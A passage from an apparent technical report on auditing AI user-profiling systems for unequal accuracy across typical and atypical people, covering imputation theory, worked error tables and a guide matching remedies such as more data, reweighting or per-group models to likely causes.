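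Two further tests can locate a fault inside the system. The first swaps the answers the system is shown for two people and measures how much accuracy drops. If it barely drops for atypical people, the system is not using the information that makes them unusual. The second replaces the stored profile with the person's raw answers. When Kinzinger and Hartmann did this with all the available answers, accuracy rose by 9.8 points in one configuration of the model Ministral 3 and by no more than 2.4 points for Qwen 3. The written profiles had lost detail. For example, one respondent chose the lowest of six options for how well a statement about getting annoyed at interruptions described her, but her profile recorded only that she does not react annoyed. If raw answers improve accuracy more for atypical people than for others, the fault is in how the system writes profiles.

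### What imputation theory says about unequal errors

Statisticians have worked out exactly how unequal errors arise in the simplest form of imputation, which gives everyone the same value. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2022), in *Fairness without Imputation*, consider two groups and a system that sees no other answers. If answers are missing at random within each group, the constant with the smallest squared error is the average over everyone whose answer is missing. The gap in error between the groups is then

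$$\big|(p_1-p_0)(m_1-m_0)^2 + (\sigma_0^2-\sigma_1^2)\big|$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the groups' shares of the missing answers, $m_0$ and $m_1$ are their average answers, and $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are their variances. A gap can therefore come from unequal shares combined with different averages, or from one group being more varied than the other.

Suppose typical people are 90% of the population and rate tradition 4.5 on average, atypical people rate it 2.5, and both groups have a variance of 1. The best single guess is 4.3. Here is how it compares with two possible remedies:

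| Filled-in value | Squared error, typical people | Squared error, atypical people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 for everyone | 1.04 | 4.24 | 1.36 |
| 3.5 for everyone (both groups count equally) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4.5 for typical people, 2.5 for atypical people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Counting both groups equally halves the error for atypical people and closes the gap, but nearly doubles the error for everyone else. Using separate values for each group is better for both, but requires the system to know which group a person is in.

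Jeong and colleagues match a remedy to each part of the formula. If the shares cause the gap, a developer can collect more data from the smaller group or resample the training data. If the averages differ, the developer can fill in values separately for each group, where this is legal and ethical. If the variances differ, one group may need a different method. Differing variances are likely when the people in one group have nothing in common except being unusual. If their variance were 3 instead of 1, a gap of 2 would remain even with separate averages.

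Filling in values by group can also backfire. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, studied this in medical records, where doctors may order a test only if they expect an abnormal result. For any filled-in value $v$, the average squared error is

$$(v-\mu_{\text{missing}})^2 + \sigma^2_{\text{missing}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{missing}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{missing}}$ are the average and variance of the answers that are missing. The group's own average is a poor choice if the members who answered differ from those who didn't. Suppose the members of a religious minority who answer a question about faith average 5, those who skip it average 3, and the average for the whole population is 3.5. Filling in 5 adds 4 to the squared error, while filling in 3.5 adds only 0.25.

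Jeanselme and colleagues prove that filling in missing values with group averages can raise a disadvantaged group's error and can widen the gap between groups. They ran simulations with 1,000 people in the disadvantaged group and 100,000 in the majority. When values went missing because of another recorded measurement, group averages lowered the disadvantaged group's error but widened the gap. The effects reversed when values went missing because of their own size, with the disadvantaged group's error rising and the gap narrowing. No method was best in every case, and methods with similar overall error could affect the disadvantaged group quite differently.

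In an audit, the auditor chooses which answers to hide, but people using a deployed system choose which questions to skip and when to stop, so the model's accuracy on hidden answers may not carry over to skipped ones. A developer who gives each value group its own model should therefore persuade some of the people who skipped a question to answer it, and compare their answers with the model's guesses.

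### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What the auditor observes | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive people change their answers in a retest, and clearer wording doesn't help | Unstable answers | Store a range, or ask again later |
| The gap disappears without people who failed attention checks | Careless answering | Report both results and leave the model alone |
| An ideal predictor has the same gap, and error falls as the system sees more answers | Too little information | Ask more questions, or choose them better |
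| More answers help a simple statistical model but not the system | The system neglects the answers | Retrain it, or give it raw answers |
| Errors lean toward the stereotype more than an ideal predictor's do | The model exaggerates usual correlations | Correct its probabilities, then retrain it |
| Error falls when the training data include more people with the same combination | Too few examples | Collect more data from such people |
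| A model trained on one value group does much better with the same shown answers | The shared model favours the majority | Give the group more weight, or its own model |

A gap can have several causes at once, and some patterns have more than one explanation, so each row is a reason to test a remedy on a small scale before adopting it fully.

Asking more questions is the most direct way to get missing information, but it takes people's time. More training data can help the system only if the new respondents resemble the people it profiles poorly. Doubling a general sample might raise the number of people with a rare combination from, say, 20 to 40, which may still be too few.

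Recommender researchers have mostly tried to change how models are trained. Li gives more weight to users for whom the model performs poorly. This makes sense if the model could learn their tastes but training does little to improve its predictions for them, because they barely affect the average error. If their answers are noisy, the extra weight can do harm by fitting the model to their mistakes, so an auditor should rule out careless answering first.

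Zhu and Caverlee's method instead adapts a general model to each user with data from people who have similar tastes. Such local models suit a small minority whose members resemble one another, but they help less when someone's combination of values is nearly unique, because there are no similar people to supply the data. The specialist models in *PAFO* have the same limitation, even though the method later merges them into one.

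A separate model for each person does not need neighbours, but it requires much more data from that person. It can also damage other abilities. When Dong and colleagues adapted an existing reward model to individual users, its scores on tests of safety and reasoning fell by as much as 20% on some datasets. A developer who chooses this remedy should therefore test both the accuracy of the profiles and the assistant's general behaviour, using people whose data were not used to choose the remedy.
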